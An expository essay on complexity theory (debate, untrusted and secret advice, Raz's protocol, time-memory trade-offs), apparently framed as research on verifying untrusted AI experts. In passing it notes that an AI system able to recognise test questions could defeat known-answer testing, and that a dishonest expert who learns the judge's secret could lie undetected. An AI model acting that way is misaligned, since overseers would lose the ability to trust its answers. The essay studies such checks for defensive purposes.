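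S₂E is the exponential version, in which the documents may have 2^O(n) bits and the judge has time to read them. Chen, Hirahara and Ren (2023), in *Symmetric Exponential Time Requires Near-Maximum Circuit Size*, proved that S₂E with one bit of advice per length contains a problem that needs circuits of 2ⁿ/n gates. For 20-bit questions that is about 52,000 gates, close to the maximum. The bit of advice tells the judge whether the method works at that length. Zeyong Li (2023), in a paper of the same title, removed the bit and made the method work at every length.

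Kannan claimed an exponential circuit lower bound in 1982 for a class that contains S₂E, but Miltersen, Vinodchandran and Watanabe later found a gap in his proof. Proofs that use a Karp–Lipton collapse could not close the gap, because they give lower bounds of only "half-exponential" size, meaning a size f(n) such that f(f(n)) is about 2ⁿ.

The new proofs have the experts find one hard table. Let D be a circuit that takes the description of a small circuit and outputs that circuit's table of answers. Descriptions are shorter than tables, so D cannot output every table, and any table it does not output is hard. The judge needs a way to choose one of these hard tables, because each question must have one correct answer.

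Li uses Oliver Korten's procedure. Given a D that turns k bits into 2k bits, the procedure builds a binary tree whose leaves each hold k bits, so that the pairs of neighbouring leaves cover every possible 2k-bit string. It then works upwards, finishing each branch before starting the next, and labels each node above the leaves with the alphabetically first k-bit string that D turns into the two strings below it. There are 2²ᵏ pairs of leaves and D has at most 2ᵏ outputs, so the procedure must reach a pair that D cannot produce. That pair, read as one 2k-bit string, is the hard table.

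A full record of the procedure would be far too long to submit, so each expert lists only the strings at the tops of the finished branches, of which there are about 2k. Anyone can rebuild a finished branch by applying D repeatedly to its top string. If the two lists imply different records, the judge finds a point where the records differ and follows the difference down the tree. She either reaches a leaf, whose correct contents she knows, or finds two different strings that D turns into the same pair, in which case the alphabetically later one is wrong. The process resembles the halving debate, but here the documents are short enough for the judge to do the narrowing herself.

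More time and a longer handbook are still not enough for the hurried judge. Chen, Hirahara and Ren also show that exponentially long debates of two statements decide a problem that no program running in 2^(kn) steps, for any fixed k, can decide with a handbook slightly shorter than the complete list of answers. The number of missing bits must grow without limit as n grows, but can grow arbitrarily slowly. *Exponential-Size Circuit Complexity is Comeager in Symmetric Exponential Time* (2026) extends Li's theorem from a single problem to almost all problems in S₂E, in a topological sense.

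The results of Chen, Hirahara and Ren and of Li hold relative to every oracle, unlike the theorem about MA_EXP. So even if both judges can consult the same people, modelled as an oracle for human judgement, two competing experts can still lead a judge with exponential time to answers that a hurried judge could not reach with any polynomial-length handbook.

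## What an untrusted expert can teach a judge in advance

The judge checks an NP witness, which helps with one question, and trusts an advice string, which helps with every question of a given length. If we vary trust and scope separately, we get four kinds of help.

| | Prepared for one question | Prepared for all questions of one length |
|---|---|---|
| The judge trusts it | the answer itself, in one bit | advice strings (P/poly) |
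| The judge has to check it | NP witnesses, interactive proofs, debates | untrusted advice |

Untrusted advice is like a handbook whose publisher has a stake in the chemist's verdicts. The publisher wrote it before anyone asked about the catalyst, so it contains no argument tailored to that case, but it may contain deliberate errors.

### What debaters cannot convey, whatever they know

Debaters in the standard model have unlimited computing power. Even if they also knew things that no program can compute, such as which programs halt, a judge without advice could not use debates to decide any problem outside PSPACE.

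To see why, fix the judge's program and a question x, and let Alice and Bob write the debate one bit at a time. A finished debate has value 1 if the judge picks Alice and 0 if she picks Bob. An unfinished debate can be extended by a 0 or a 1. Its value is the larger of the two extended debates' values if Alice writes the next bit, and the smaller if Bob does. The value at the start is then 1 exactly when Alice can force a win.

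A program can compute this starting value by going through all possible debates in order. If a debate has 1,000 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, but the program stores only the one it is working on, plus one bit per position for the value of a continuation it has already tried. That takes 2,000 bits, in addition to the judge's working memory. So if debates decide a problem, this program decides it too, in polynomial memory. This is true whatever the debaters know, because the program tries everything they could write.

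Debate therefore cannot settle the unary halting problem, which asks whether the n-th pair of a program and an input halts. Even if Alice and Bob both know the answer for every n, under any debate rules there are infinitely many n for which the debater with the wrong answer can force a win. If there were only finitely many, we could write the correct answers for those n into the judge's program, and the program above would then solve an unsolvable problem. But one trusted bit per length gives the judge every answer.

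The judge could believe Alice and be right whenever Alice is honest, but then she would be treating Alice's word as trusted advice. Questioning two cooperating experts separately does not help either, because it works only for problems in NEXP, and a program with enough time can solve all of those.

The same limits apply if the experts speak before the question x arrives. The judge needs a guarantee against every liar, including one who happens to have guessed x, so a protocol in which the experts speak early is still a valid protocol for x.

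### Universal witnesses

P/poly puts no condition on how hard it is to find the advice. Goldreich and Meir (2014), in *Input-Oblivious Proof Systems and a Uniform Complexity Perspective on P/poly*, study the effect of adding one. The class shrinks to P if a polynomial-time program must be able to write the advice, but we get several classes between P and P/poly if the judge only has to be able to check it.

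The simplest is ONP, the input-oblivious version of NP, which Lance Fortnow, Rahul Santhanam and Ryan Williams introduced in 2009. A problem S is in ONP if there is a polynomial-time program V that meets two conditions:

- Completeness: for every length n, there is a string w of polynomial length such that V(x, w) accepts for every x of length n in S.
- Soundness: if x is not in S, V(x, w) rejects for every string w.

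Goldreich and Meir call w a universal witness. Only the honest expert has to choose w without seeing the question. Soundness is the same as for NP, so even a liar who knows the question cannot convince the judge of a false claim.

The lists of bases for the Miller–Rabin test are universal witnesses for the question "Is this number composite?" A prime passes the test for every base, so even a dishonest supplier's list can't make the judge call a prime composite. A poor list can make her miss a composite. For example, if she uses the twelve primes up to 37 for 79-bit numbers, she will miss the composite that passes all twelve. The same reasoning shows that ONP contains RP, the class of problems for which a polynomial-time program with coin tosses never accepts wrongly and accepts each "yes" question with probability at least 1/2.

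A universal witness can also be a collection of ordinary witnesses. If a problem in NP is sparse, meaning that the answer is yes for only polynomially many questions of each length, the expert can send a witness for every one of them. Gajulapalli and colleagues offer grid colouring as a natural example, which asks whether we can colour an n × m grid with c colours so that no square has four corners of the same colour. We write each question as n ones, a zero, m ones, a zero and c ones, so there are only 4,656 questions of length 100. The expert sends one colouring for each grid that has one, at most 3.8 million cells in all, and the judge looks up her grid and checks the colouring. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for this problem, even with coin tosses.

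Problems with a single meaningful question per length are sparse too, so if they are in NP, they are in ONP. Goldreich and Meir use this to show that ONP is larger than P, provided that some problem whose witnesses can be checked in time 2^O(n) cannot be solved in time 2^O(n). The unary halting problem also has one question per length, but it has no witnesses of polynomial length, because a program may run for so many steps before it halts that even the number of steps is too long to write in polynomial length.

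### Handbooks that the judge checks as she uses them

Every problem in ONP is in both NP and P/poly, because a universal witness can also serve as trusted advice. Fortnow, Santhanam and Williams proved that ONP = NP exactly when NP is contained in P/poly.

If every NP problem has universal witnesses, it follows immediately that every NP problem has advice. The converse also holds. Suppose a handbook of polynomial length is enough to decide correctly which weddings have a three-table seating plan. The host can use it to find plans, as in the proof of the Karp–Lipton theorem, so the expert sends a circuit that carries out the whole search. V runs the circuit on the wedding in question and accepts only if the resulting plan keeps every quarrelling pair apart, so no circuit can make V accept a wedding that has no valid plan.

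Translating another NP problem into the wedding problem can turn questions of the same length into wedding instances of different lengths, so the expert sends a circuit for each length that can occur.

For the hardest problems in NP, if a trustworthy handbook of polynomial length exists, so does one whose "yes" answers the judge can check as she uses it. She therefore loses nothing on those answers by refusing to trust the publisher.

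The proof needs a way to turn answers into witnesses, and some problems may not have one. Goldreich and Meir leave open whether ONP contains every problem in both NP and P/poly, but they describe a setting with an oracle in which it does not.

Suppose everyone can query a random function F, which takes 65 × 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs and returns 100-bit strings. A judge must decide whether a given 100-bit string x is ever an output. A "yes" has a short witness, an input that F sends to x. On average, about 75 of the 2¹⁰⁰ strings are never outputs. A trusted handbook can list them in 7,500 bits, less than a page, and the judge answers "yes" for every other string.

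An untrusted publisher cannot give the judge the same knowledge in a universal witness. The witness would have to let her find, for any x not on the list, an input that F sends to x. These inputs are unrelated to one another, so a string of polynomial length can supply only a tiny fraction of them. The true list is short and easy to use, but she cannot verify it from the list alone.

### A lesson before the exam

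An untrusted expert can do more if the judge questions him. In an input-oblivious interactive proof, they talk before either knows what question the judge will have to answer. The judge takes notes, then answers the question without the expert.

Formally, Goldreich and Meir split the judge into V₁, who talks to the expert and knows only n, and V₂, who receives x and V₁'s notes. The conditions are the usual ones. If the answer is "yes", the honest expert's lesson makes V₂ accept with probability at least 2/3. If it is "no", no lesson makes V₂ accept with probability above 1/3. The class of problems with such lessons is OIP, and their theorem is

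OIP = PSPACE ∩ P/poly.

Suppose first that a problem is in OIP. The lesson and the exam together form an interactive proof, so the problem is in PSPACE. It is also in P/poly, because repeating the lesson with the honest expert enough times brings the error probability on each question below 2⁻ⁿ. As in the proof that BPP lies inside P/poly, some set of notes then gives the right answer to all 2ⁿ questions, and those notes can serve as advice.

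Suppose that S is in both PSPACE and P/poly. Then a program M decides S in polynomial memory, and a circuit C of polynomial size decides all questions of length n. In the lesson, the expert sends C and claims that it agrees with M on every question of length n. A program can check this claim in polynomial memory by going through the 2ⁿ questions one at a time and comparing the two answers. Checking the claim is therefore a PSPACE problem, so the expert can prove the claim by an ordinary interactive proof. If he convinces the judge, she writes down C; otherwise she writes down a circuit that always outputs "no". In the exam she runs the circuit she wrote down.

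Goldreich and Meir use a version of the interactive proof in which an honest expert always convinces the judge of a true claim. A dishonest expert can make her accept a faulty circuit with probability at most 1/3. If she repeats the proof 64 times and accepts only if it succeeds every time, that probability falls below 2⁻¹⁰⁰. One lesson on 100-bit questions then prepares her for all of them, about 10³⁰ in total.

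A grandmaster whom the chess amateur does not trust can convince her about any single position, as long as he is there to answer her questions. He can prepare her to judge positions without him only if small circuits can judge them, and nobody knows whether they can. Goldreich and Meir point out that proving PSPACE is not contained in P/poly is equivalent to proving that OIP is smaller than IP, which means finding something that an expert can prove to a judge but cannot teach her in advance.

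OMA is the class of problems a judge can decide when the expert may send only one message, before the exam, and the judge then tosses coins. If PSPACE is in P/poly, then PSPACE = MA, because the expert can send a circuit that computes all his replies. That circuit depends only on the length of the question, so he can send it in advance, and the same assumption therefore gives PSPACE = OMA. Goldreich and Meir report the same result for EXP and NEXP, crediting Fortnow, Santhanam and Williams.

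A useful lesson has to leave the judge with something she could not have produced herself. Ordinary interactive proofs don't have to do this. A zero-knowledge proof, for example, convinces a judge that a claim is true while giving her nothing she could not have computed alone. Goldreich and Meir show that a zero-knowledge lesson, by contrast, is nearly useless.

Suppose there is a zero-knowledge lesson for S, and suppose the judge can generate some question z of length n whose answer is "yes". By zero knowledge, she can use z to write notes that no efficient test can distinguish from those of a real lesson. Notes from a real lesson work for every question of length n, so her imitation works for the question x that she wants to answer. She can therefore decide S without the expert, which puts S in BPP. The only exceptions are problems whose "yes" questions are hard to find.

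The theorem OIP = PSPACE ∩ P/poly has a practical weakness. To prove that C is right about all 10³⁰ questions, the honest expert needs something like the power to go through them all, which no AI system has. Once he has written a universal witness, he has much less to do, because the judge checks only the answer she uses.

### Advice that can fail only by silence

In ONP, a lying expert can still make the judge answer "no" when the answer is "yes" by leaving a grid's colouring out of his list. Scott Aaronson closed this gap in *The Learnability of Quantum States* (2007), which also defined untrusted advice. He calls the class YP, for "Yoda Polynomial-Time", because the *Star Wars* character's sayings are general enough to suit any occasion.

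A problem L is in YP if there is a polynomial-time program A such that

- for every length n, some string yₙ of polynomial length makes A(x, yₙ) give the right answer to every question x of length n, and
- for every string y, A(x, y) gives either the right answer or "don't know".

A problem is in YP exactly when both it and its opposite, with "yes" and "no" swapped, are in ONP. If the judge has a universal witness for each problem, she tries both and says "don't know" if neither works. Conversely, a good string yₙ is a universal witness for both problems.

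Grid colouring may not be in YP, because nobody knows a short proof that a grid has no colouring. But a single trusted number would remove the need for one. Suppose someone the judge trusts tells her that exactly k of the questions of length 100 have the answer "yes". If a stranger then gives her valid colourings for k different grids of that length, she knows that no others of that length have one. Since k is at most 4,656, she needs to trust only 13 bits, even though the stranger may supply up to 3.8 million cells.

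Aaronson was interested in quantum advice, a quantum state that depends only on the length of the question. A quantum computer could use such a state, but writing it down may take exponentially many ordinary bits. He proposed giving the judge a short trusted list of test questions with their correct answers. She tries an untrusted state on these and, if it passes, uses it on her own question. In the 2007 paper, he proved that this method gives correct answers to most questions. Aaronson and Drucker (2010), in *A Full Characterization of Quantum Advice*, extended the guarantee to all questions. They proved that trusted quantum advice is exactly as powerful as untrusted quantum advice combined with a trusted string of ordinary bits.

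The main tool is a lemma about any finite family of yes/no functions on n-bit questions. Every function f in the family is the majority vote of about n functions from the family, each of which has a short list of questions and answers that no other member matches. If the family has 2ᵃ members, the length of each list is proportional to a. A judge who has trusted copies of these lists can therefore force an untrusted expert to give her the right functions, then take their majority vote to compute f.

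For ordinary handbooks, this method does not reduce how much she has to trust, because a trusted handbook of a bits already specifies f, while the lists contain on the order of n × a answers. The method is useful for quantum advice because nobody knows how to replace the quantum state with a string that the judge could use in polynomial time.

### Two competing teachers

In the class S₂P, two competing experts each write one document after reading the question, and the one who is right has an irrefutable document. *Oblivious Symmetric Alternation* (Chakaravarthy and Roy, 2006) defines O₂P by requiring that the irrefutable documents depend only on the question's length. One expert has a single document that wins every "yes" question of length n, and the other has one that wins every "no" question of that length. The two documents together can serve as advice, so P/poly contains O₂P, which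 in turn contains ONP and BPP.

Chakaravarthy and Roy proved that if P/poly contains NP, the polynomial hierarchy collapses to O₂P. In the proof, each teacher hands in a circuit for the seating problem, and a single correct circuit works for all questions of the same length. Conversely, if O₂P contains NP, so does P/poly. Two competing teachers can therefore prepare a judge for every problem in NP exactly when a trusted handbook could.

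Beyond the exam question, a judge may have follow-up questions that depend on earlier answers, and the teachers can't know in advance which ones she will ask. Hirsch and Volkovich (2025), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Linear Ordering Principle*, proved that one pair of documents is enough for all of them, even if some are badly posed, meaning that neither teacher has a winning document. Her procedure checks each teacher's document against itself as well as against the other's. It works because the documents are ready before she chooses her questions. For S₂P, where the documents may depend on the question, it is still open whether the same result holds.

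Hirsch and Volkovich use this result to compare the known versions of the Karp–Lipton theorem. The strongest collapses the hierarchy to the class of problems a judge can solve by asking a series of OMA questions, where a single untrusted teacher has sent one message in advance. They show that this class lies inside O₂P.

Gajulapalli and colleagues showed that no single polynomial bounds the size of what competing teachers can teach in advance. For every k, they construct a problem in O₂P that no circuits of size n^k can decide. For 100-bit questions and circuits of size 10,000, their encoding describes each circuit in at most 664,386 bits. There are twice as many possible tables of answers to the first 664,387 questions as there are such descriptions, so at least half of the tables come from no circuit of this size. The teachers single out one table that no such circuit produces, using the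 tree procedure that Li used for S₂E. This table gives the correct answers to the first 664,387 questions, and the answer to every other question is "no".

Both teachers can write their documents beforehand because the procedure never uses the question. Kannan's 1982 argument could not have given this result, because it works only for classes that contain NP, and O₂P probably does not. His argument also does not identify which problem is hard, whereas Gajulapalli and colleagues define theirs explicitly.

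They also proved a hierarchy theorem. If the judge's time limit, and with it the length of the documents, rises from t(n) to t(n)^c for any c > 1, two competing teachers can always teach her something new.

If we fix the documents, a judge with time t becomes a circuit of size about t log t. If she has slightly more than t⁴ steps, the teachers can prepare her for a problem that circuits of that size can't solve. So raising her time from t to t^4.1 always helps. Suppose that raising it from t to t^1.1 added nothing. Then raising it from t^1.1 to t^1.21 would add nothing either, and 15 such steps would take us past t^4.1 with no gain, which is a contradiction.

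The number of questions that might come up also matters. Suppose that a polynomial-time program can recognise a sparse set of questions that includes every "yes" question, which we will call the syllabus. Then if the problem is in S₂P, it is also in O₂P. Alice writes down her winning document for each question on the syllabus that she can win, and Bob does the same. In the exam, the judge takes Alice's document for the question and tests it against all of Bob's documents. Alice's document beats them all if the correct answer is "yes" and loses to at least one if it is "no". Judges with exponential time can treat all 2ⁿ questions as the syllabus, so S₂E = O₂E, which means that competing experts gain nothing from seeing the question at that scale.

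If the teachers may also reply to each other, the judge can learn any problem in PSPACE ∩ P/poly, and the proof needs no algebra. Each teacher submits a circuit for the problem. If the circuits differ, the honest teacher names a question on which they disagree, and the teachers debate it in the usual way. The honest teacher can win the debate no matter who chose the question, so the judge keeps the winner's circuit. If nobody names a disagreement, the circuits agree everywhere, because otherwise the honest teacher would have named one.

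Debate still works when everyone can query an oracle, so this lesson does too, provided that the queries have polynomial length. In the example of the random function F, each teacher hands in a list of the strings they claim F never outputs. The honest teacher names a string on only one of the lists. The teacher who left it off must show an input that F maps to it, and the judge checks with one query. An interactive lesson from a single teacher is not guaranteed to work, because IP = PSPACE can fail with an oracle. For questions that depend on human judgement, two competing teachers are therefore safer than one.

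### What the judge has to take on trust

An untrusted expert can prepare a judge for exactly the problems in both PSPACE and P/poly. For the other problems in P/poly, she needs advice from someone she trusts. The length of the advice does not determine whether she needs that trust. An untrusted expert cannot safely teach her the one bit per length that decides the unary halting problem, but could teach her a circuit with millions of gates if it gives the same answers as a program that needs only polynomial memory.

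The judge also needs that program, M, before the lesson starts, because the expert proves that his circuit agrees with M. So she must already know what makes an answer right, even if she could never work one out in the time she has.

Much of the chemist's handbook may meet this condition. If a simulation that fits in polynomial memory can derive boiling points from physical laws she knows, then a publisher she does not trust could in principle convince her that his circuit for boiling points is correct. Her program has to contain those laws from the start. She cannot derive a government's list of controlled compounds by computation, so she has to trust someone for it.

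The list in force today is finite, so theorems about complexity classes do not settle its case. But it resembles Irving and colleagues' unrevealed coin. If Alice says a compound is on the list, Bob says it is not, and the judge can consult nobody else, she may hear exactly the same debate whichever of them is lying.

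## Background knowledge kept secret from the expert

In every protocol so far, the experts could read the judge's advice. A judge who hides the advice can need far less of it. Suppose a handbook covers 1,048,576 catalysts, each with a 20-bit number, and gives one bit for each, 1 if the product is left-handed and 0 if it is right-handed. If the outcomes follow no pattern, advice that the expert can read must have about a million bits to settle them all. But if the judge is a chemist who holds 210 bits hidden from the expert, she can ask him about any one catalyst, and the chance that she accepts a false answer is at most about 2%.

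Ran Raz proved the general result in *Quantum Information and the PCP Theorem* (2005). He showed that a judge whose advice is a suitable quantum state can check the answer to any yes/no problem of the kind we have been using, decidable or not, in one exchange with an untrusted expert. He calls these problems languages, and wrote the result as "QIP/qpoly contains all languages". The judge measures the state to get an ordinary random string, and exchanges only ordinary text with the expert. In the abstract of the journal version, *Quantum information and the pcp theorem* (2009), Raz therefore also states that IP/rpoly contains all languages, as long as the judge keeps her random advice secret from the expert. Aaronson, in *QMA/qpoly ⊆ PSPACE/poly*, also points out that the result makes no essential use of quantum mechanics.

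### Random advice

The "r" in rpoly stands for "randomised". For each input length n, we fix a probability distribution over strings of polynomial length, and the judge receives one string drawn from it. The expert may know the distribution but not the string. Completeness and soundness are defined as before, except that the probabilities are now also taken over the draw of the string.

Random advice gives a judge who works alone no more power than fixed advice. *Bounds on the power of proofs and advice in general physical theories* (2015) notes that BPP/rpoly = P/poly. The argument that turned coin tosses into advice also proves this.

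When there is an expert, we have to decide who sees the randomly drawn advice. Aaronson's rule is that only the judge does. If the expert saw it too, random advice would again give the judge no more power than a fixed string.

### From a handbook to a polynomial

A handbook with only four catalysts, numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11, shows how the protocol works. Suppose that 01 and 10 give left-handed products and the other two give right-handed ones. The polynomial

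A(u, v) = u + v − 2uv

has the value 1 at (0, 1) and (1, 0), and 0 at (0, 0) and (1, 1). If we do all arithmetic modulo 11, u and v can be any numbers from 0 to 10. The polynomial then has a value at 121 points, of which only four are entries in the handbook. At (2, 5), for example, it is 2 + 5 − 20 = −13, which is 9 modulo 11.

We can do the same for the large handbook, modulo the prime 1,009. For each catalyst c, let χ_c(z) be a product of 20 factors, one for each bit of c. The j-th factor is z_j if the j-th bit of c is 1, and 1 − z_j if it is 0. On strings of zeros and ones, χ_c is 1 at c and 0 everywhere else. If T(c) is the handbook's bit for catalyst c, then

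A(z) = the sum, over all catalysts c, of T(c) × χ_c(z)

agrees with the handbook on every entry, and its degree is at most 20. Theorists call A the low-degree extension of the table.

The protocol's four steps follow the classical version that *Streaming Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Cormode, Dall'Agnol and colleagues, 2023) describes for looking up an entry in a long stream of data.

1. Before any question arrives, someone the judge trusts picks a point r at random, with 20 coordinates between 0 and 1,008, and computes A(r). The judge stores r and A(r).
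2. When she receives a question x, the judge picks a random nonzero number s and computes d = (r − x)/s. The line x + td passes through x at t = 0 and through r at t = s. She sends the expert x and d, and keeps s to herself.
3. The expert replies with a polynomial g(t) of degree at most 20, which he claims is equal to A(x + td).
4. The judge checks that g(s) = A(r). If so, she takes g(0) as the answer to her question. If not, she rejects.

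In the four-catalyst handbook, suppose the secret is r = (2, 5) with A(r) = 9, and the judge asks about catalyst 10. The judge draws s = 4. Then r − x = (1, 5), and dividing by 4 modulo 11 gives d = (3, 4). An honest expert substitutes u = 1 + 3t and v = 4t into A and sends 1 + 10t + 9t². At t = 4 this polynomial is 185, which is 9 modulo 11 and matches A(r), so it passes. At t = 0 it is 1, so the product is left-handed.

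A liar who wants the judge to believe "right-handed" needs a polynomial with g(0) = 0. He could send 6t + 3t², which agrees with the true polynomial at t = 1 and t = 2. But s is 4, where his polynomial's value is 6 instead of 9, so the judge rejects it. He would have succeeded if s had been 1 or 2, and since he does not know s, his chance was 2 in 10.

### The error bound

For the large handbook, let p(t) = A(x + td) be the true polynomial on the line, and suppose the expert sends some g with g(0) ≠ p(0). Then g − p is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most 20, so it has at most 20 roots, none of which is 0. The judge accepts only if s is one of these roots.

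The expert has seen x and d. For each nonzero s, exactly one secret point, x + sd, would have led the judge to send this d, and all these points were equally likely. So from his point of view, s is equally likely to be any of the 1,008 nonzero numbers. He succeeds with probability at most 20/1008, or about 2%. (In the very unlikely case that r = x, the judge already has the answer and need not ask.)

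This holds however much computing power the expert has. The bound is exact because he can choose 20 nonzero values of t and add to p a polynomial that is zero at those values and changes the answer at t = 0.

### The size of the secret

A number below 1,009 fits in 10 bits. The secret consists of 21 such numbers (20 coordinates and one value), so it takes 210 bits. The judge sends 220 bits, and the expert replies with 21 coefficients, which take 210 bits. The handbook takes 131 kilobytes.

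We can shorten the secret by using fewer variables and letting each take more than two values on the handbook's entries. This raises the degree of A, which increases both the error and the length of the reply.

| Values per variable | Variables | Secret | Reply | Error at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 210 bits | 210 bits | 20/1008 ≈ 2.0% |
| 4 | 10 | 110 bits | 310 bits | 30/1008 ≈ 3.0% |
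| 16 | 5 | 60 bits | 760 bits | 75/1008 ≈ 7.4% |
| 32 | 4 | 50 bits | 1,250 bits | 124/1008 ≈ 12.3% |

For n-bit questions, Raz uses about √n values per variable, which keeps the secret's length proportional to n.

A larger prime reduces the error. *Verifying Computations with Streaming Interactive Proofs* (Cormode, Thaler and Yi, 2011) uses the prime 2⁶¹ − 1 in its experiments. With that prime and 20 variables, the secret grows to 1,281 bits and the error falls below one in 10¹⁷.

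The argument works whatever the table contains, so the theorem holds for all languages. For 100-bit questions, for example, the table could record which of 2¹⁰⁰ programs halt. With arithmetic modulo 10,007, the secret is 101 numbers of 14 bits each, or 1,414 bits, and the error is below 1%. The judge performs a few thousand arithmetic operations.

### Why the expert must not see the secret

An expert who learns r before he replies can work out s and then send a polynomial that has the right value at s and the wrong value at 0. After he replies, the judge can safely publish the secret.

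Secrecy also explains why the theorem does not contradict the counting argument. Roughly one in 1,009 of all possible handbooks fits any given secret, so she cannot identify the true handbook from her 210 bits or use them to answer even one question. The expert supplies all the facts, and the secret lets her notice when he departs from the handbook. If he could read her advice, she could decide only problems in PSPACE/poly.

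IP and PSPACE are equal without advice but differ with random advice. A program with polynomial memory and random advice has no prover to question and still decides only the languages in PSPACE/poly. Aaronson writes that results of this sort should make any complexity theorist "a little queasy", partly because they do not preserve the known relations between classes.

The judge also has to ask a question that depends on her secret. Aaronson studies the case where she asks nothing and the expert sends one message. A trusted adviser can split the table of a million facts into 1,024 pieces of 1,024 bits and encode each piece so that the encodings of any two different pieces differ in a constant fraction of positions. The adviser picks one position at random and gives the judge that position and the bit there from every encoded piece, about 1,024 bits in all. The expert sends the whole piece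 that contains the answer. The judge encodes it and compares the bit at her position with the one the adviser gave her. If the expert altered the piece, she notices with constant probability.

Aaronson proves that this is nearly the best possible. Up to a constant factor, the length of the secret times the length of the message must be at least the size of the table. For 100-bit questions, at least one of the two would have to be on the order of 2⁵⁰ bits long, or about 140 terabytes.

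To prove this, suppose the expert's message has m bits. We can make the judge's error on any one false message much smaller than 2⁻ᵐ by giving her O(m) independent secrets. She can then try all 2ᵐ messages herself and accept if one of them convinces her. She no longer needs the expert, so her secrets together must hold about as many bits as the table. This argument fails for Raz's protocol because each secret leads to a different line, and so to a different honest reply.

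A question that consists only of coin tosses unrelated to the secret does not help either. In both cases, a judge with polynomial-length random advice can decide only the problems in NP/poly, whose "yes" answers have witnesses that she could check with ordinary advice. A judge with exponential time needs no question, because the expert sends her the entire table and she computes its polynomial at r herself and compares the result with A(r).

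### What the expert and the adviser must know

To find A on a line, the honest expert has to compute its value at 21 points, and each value is a sum over all 1,048,576 entries. That is about 22 million terms, which a computer can add very quickly. The same computation is infeasible for a table with 2¹⁰⁰ entries, unless the table has enough structure to give a shortcut. For undecidable languages, the honest expert needs answers that no program could compute.

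The expert also has to have every entry right. Changing the bit of one catalyst c changes A(r) by χ_c(r), up to its sign. That change is zero only if one of the 20 coordinates of r takes the one value that makes its factor zero, which happens about 2% of the time. An honest expert who is mistaken about a single catalyst in a million therefore fails the check about 98% of the time, whichever catalyst the judge asks about, even if he answers her question correctly. The protocol would reject nearly everyone if it relied on facts that chemists still dispute.

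Whoever prepares the secret must have the same table, and the judge must trust them. Cormode, Thaler and Yi show that the judge can prepare the secret herself if she can read the whole table once. She picks r, starts a running total at zero, and reads the entries in any order, adding χ_c(r) to the total for each entry c whose bit is 1. The final total is A(r), and she stores only r, the total and some working space.

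Cormode, Thaler and Yi consider a business that uploads its records to a cloud service and deletes its own copies. It can later ask for any record and check the reply without trusting the service. A similar method with a longer conversation lets it check the sum of the records in any range chosen after the upload. In the same way, a chemist who borrowed the handbook for a day could return it, keep 210 bits, and later look up one entry through an AI system she does not trust. Without the system's help, she would have to keep about a million bits to be ready for any question.

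### One secret for each question

In the four-catalyst example, the first line passes through (1, 0) and the secret point (2, 5). Suppose the judge uses the same secret to ask about catalyst 01. Her new line passes through (0, 1) and (2, 5). The two lines meet only at (2, 5), so the expert finds the secret point by solving two equations. He can do this before he answers the second question, so he can already lie in that answer.

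The judge therefore needs a new secret each time. Five thousand 210-bit secrets take up about as much space as the whole handbook, so if she needs more than that, she might as well keep the handbook. The same holds for a judge model that runs in many copies. If the secret is part of its weights, two copies that ask the same expert about different catalysts reveal the secret.

Raz shows how a judge can get two answers from one secret if she has both questions at the start. She sends the expert the plane that contains both questions and the secret point, and the expert returns a polynomial in two variables with up to 231 coefficients. The error bound stays the same. For more questions she can send a higher-dimensional space, but the reply soon becomes too long. With six questions it has 230,230 coefficients, or 2.3 million bits, more than twice the length of the handbook.

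### Testing a source on known answers

People already use hidden knowledge when they test a source on questions whose answers they know. Suppose the chemist knows 49 entries of the handbook. She mixes them with the one she needs, in random order, and asks about all 50. If the expert cannot tell which question is the real one and lies about a single catalyst, she believes the lie with probability 1/50, the same 2%. Her 49 entries take up about 1,000 bits.

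Testing an expert on answers the judge already knows fails if he can guess which answer she needs. A salesman for one catalyst has no reason to lie about the other 49, so his true answers about them give her no evidence about his own product. The same applies to an AI system that can recognise test questions. In Raz's protocol, the judge tells the expert which catalyst she is asking about, but he gains nothing from it because she checks him against the value at a random point. Unlike a known answer, which tests one entry of the handbook, that value tests every entry at once, including the one he wants to lie about.

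In exchange, the protocol demands much more of the expert. An expert who knows only part of the handbook can still do well on known questions, and the chemist can take a wrong answer into account. But if he fails Raz's check, she cannot tell whether he lied about her catalyst or made an honest mistake about another.

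## Advice as the stored result of earlier computation

The entries in the catalyst handbook followed no pattern, so the judge could not have worked them out by reasoning. But an advice string can also hold answers that somebody computed beforehand. Such a string saves the judge reasoning but tells her only what she could have found out herself with enough time. This is the first point at which advice does not match background knowledge.

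### Trading memory for time

Cryptographers have studied how much computation a stored table can save. Let f map each number from 1 to N to a number in the same range. Computing f(x) takes one step, but given y, there is no known shortcut for finding an x with f(x) = y. Ciphers give functions like this, where x is the secret key and y is a fixed message encrypted with that key.

A codebreaker who wants x has two obvious methods. She can try all N keys, which takes N steps and no memory. Or she can compute f for every key and store the results before she sees y, and then find x with one lookup.

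*A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off* (Hellman, 1980) describes a method for inverting a function f that takes less time per inversion than exhaustive search and less memory than a full lookup table. *The Function-Inversion Problem* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan, 2019) calls the stored table in such methods an "advice string". The name fits because the table depends on f but not on y, the value the codebreaker will have to invert.

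For a small example, let f(x) be the remainder when 3ˣ is divided by 17. Starting from 1 and applying f repeatedly gives the chain 1, 3, 10, 8, 16. The codebreaker stores only the two ends, 1 and 16. Suppose she later needs an x with f(x) = 8. She applies f to 8 and gets 16, the stored end of the chain. She then starts again from 1 and applies f until she reaches 8. The number just before it is 10, and 3¹⁰ = 59,049 does leave remainder 8. With the two stored numbers, she can find such an x for 3, 10, 8 or 16, applying f four times in each case.

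When N is large, the codebreaker stores the ends of m chains of t steps each. Most functions send some different numbers to the same value, so two chains can merge and cover the same numbers from then on. A new chain has t chances to hit one of the roughly mt numbers already covered, so it merges with probability about mt²/N. Hellman therefore stops adding chains when mt² = N. One table then covers only about 1/t of the numbers, so he builds t tables, each from a slightly altered version of f. Chains from different tables can reach the same number without merging, because they continue differently afterwards.

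In total, the codebreaker stores M = mt pairs of ends and takes T = t² steps, t for each of the t tables. So

T × M² = t² × m²t² = (mt²)² = N².

If N = 2⁶⁰ and m = t = 2²⁰, both M and T are 2⁴⁰. The table below assumes a machine that computes f a billion times per second.

| Method for N = 2⁶⁰ | Storage | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| try every key | none | up to 36 years |
| chains, t = 2²⁰ | 2⁴⁰ pairs, 16 terabytes | 18 minutes |
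| chains, t = 2¹⁰ | 2⁵⁰ pairs, 17,000 terabytes | a thousandth of a second |
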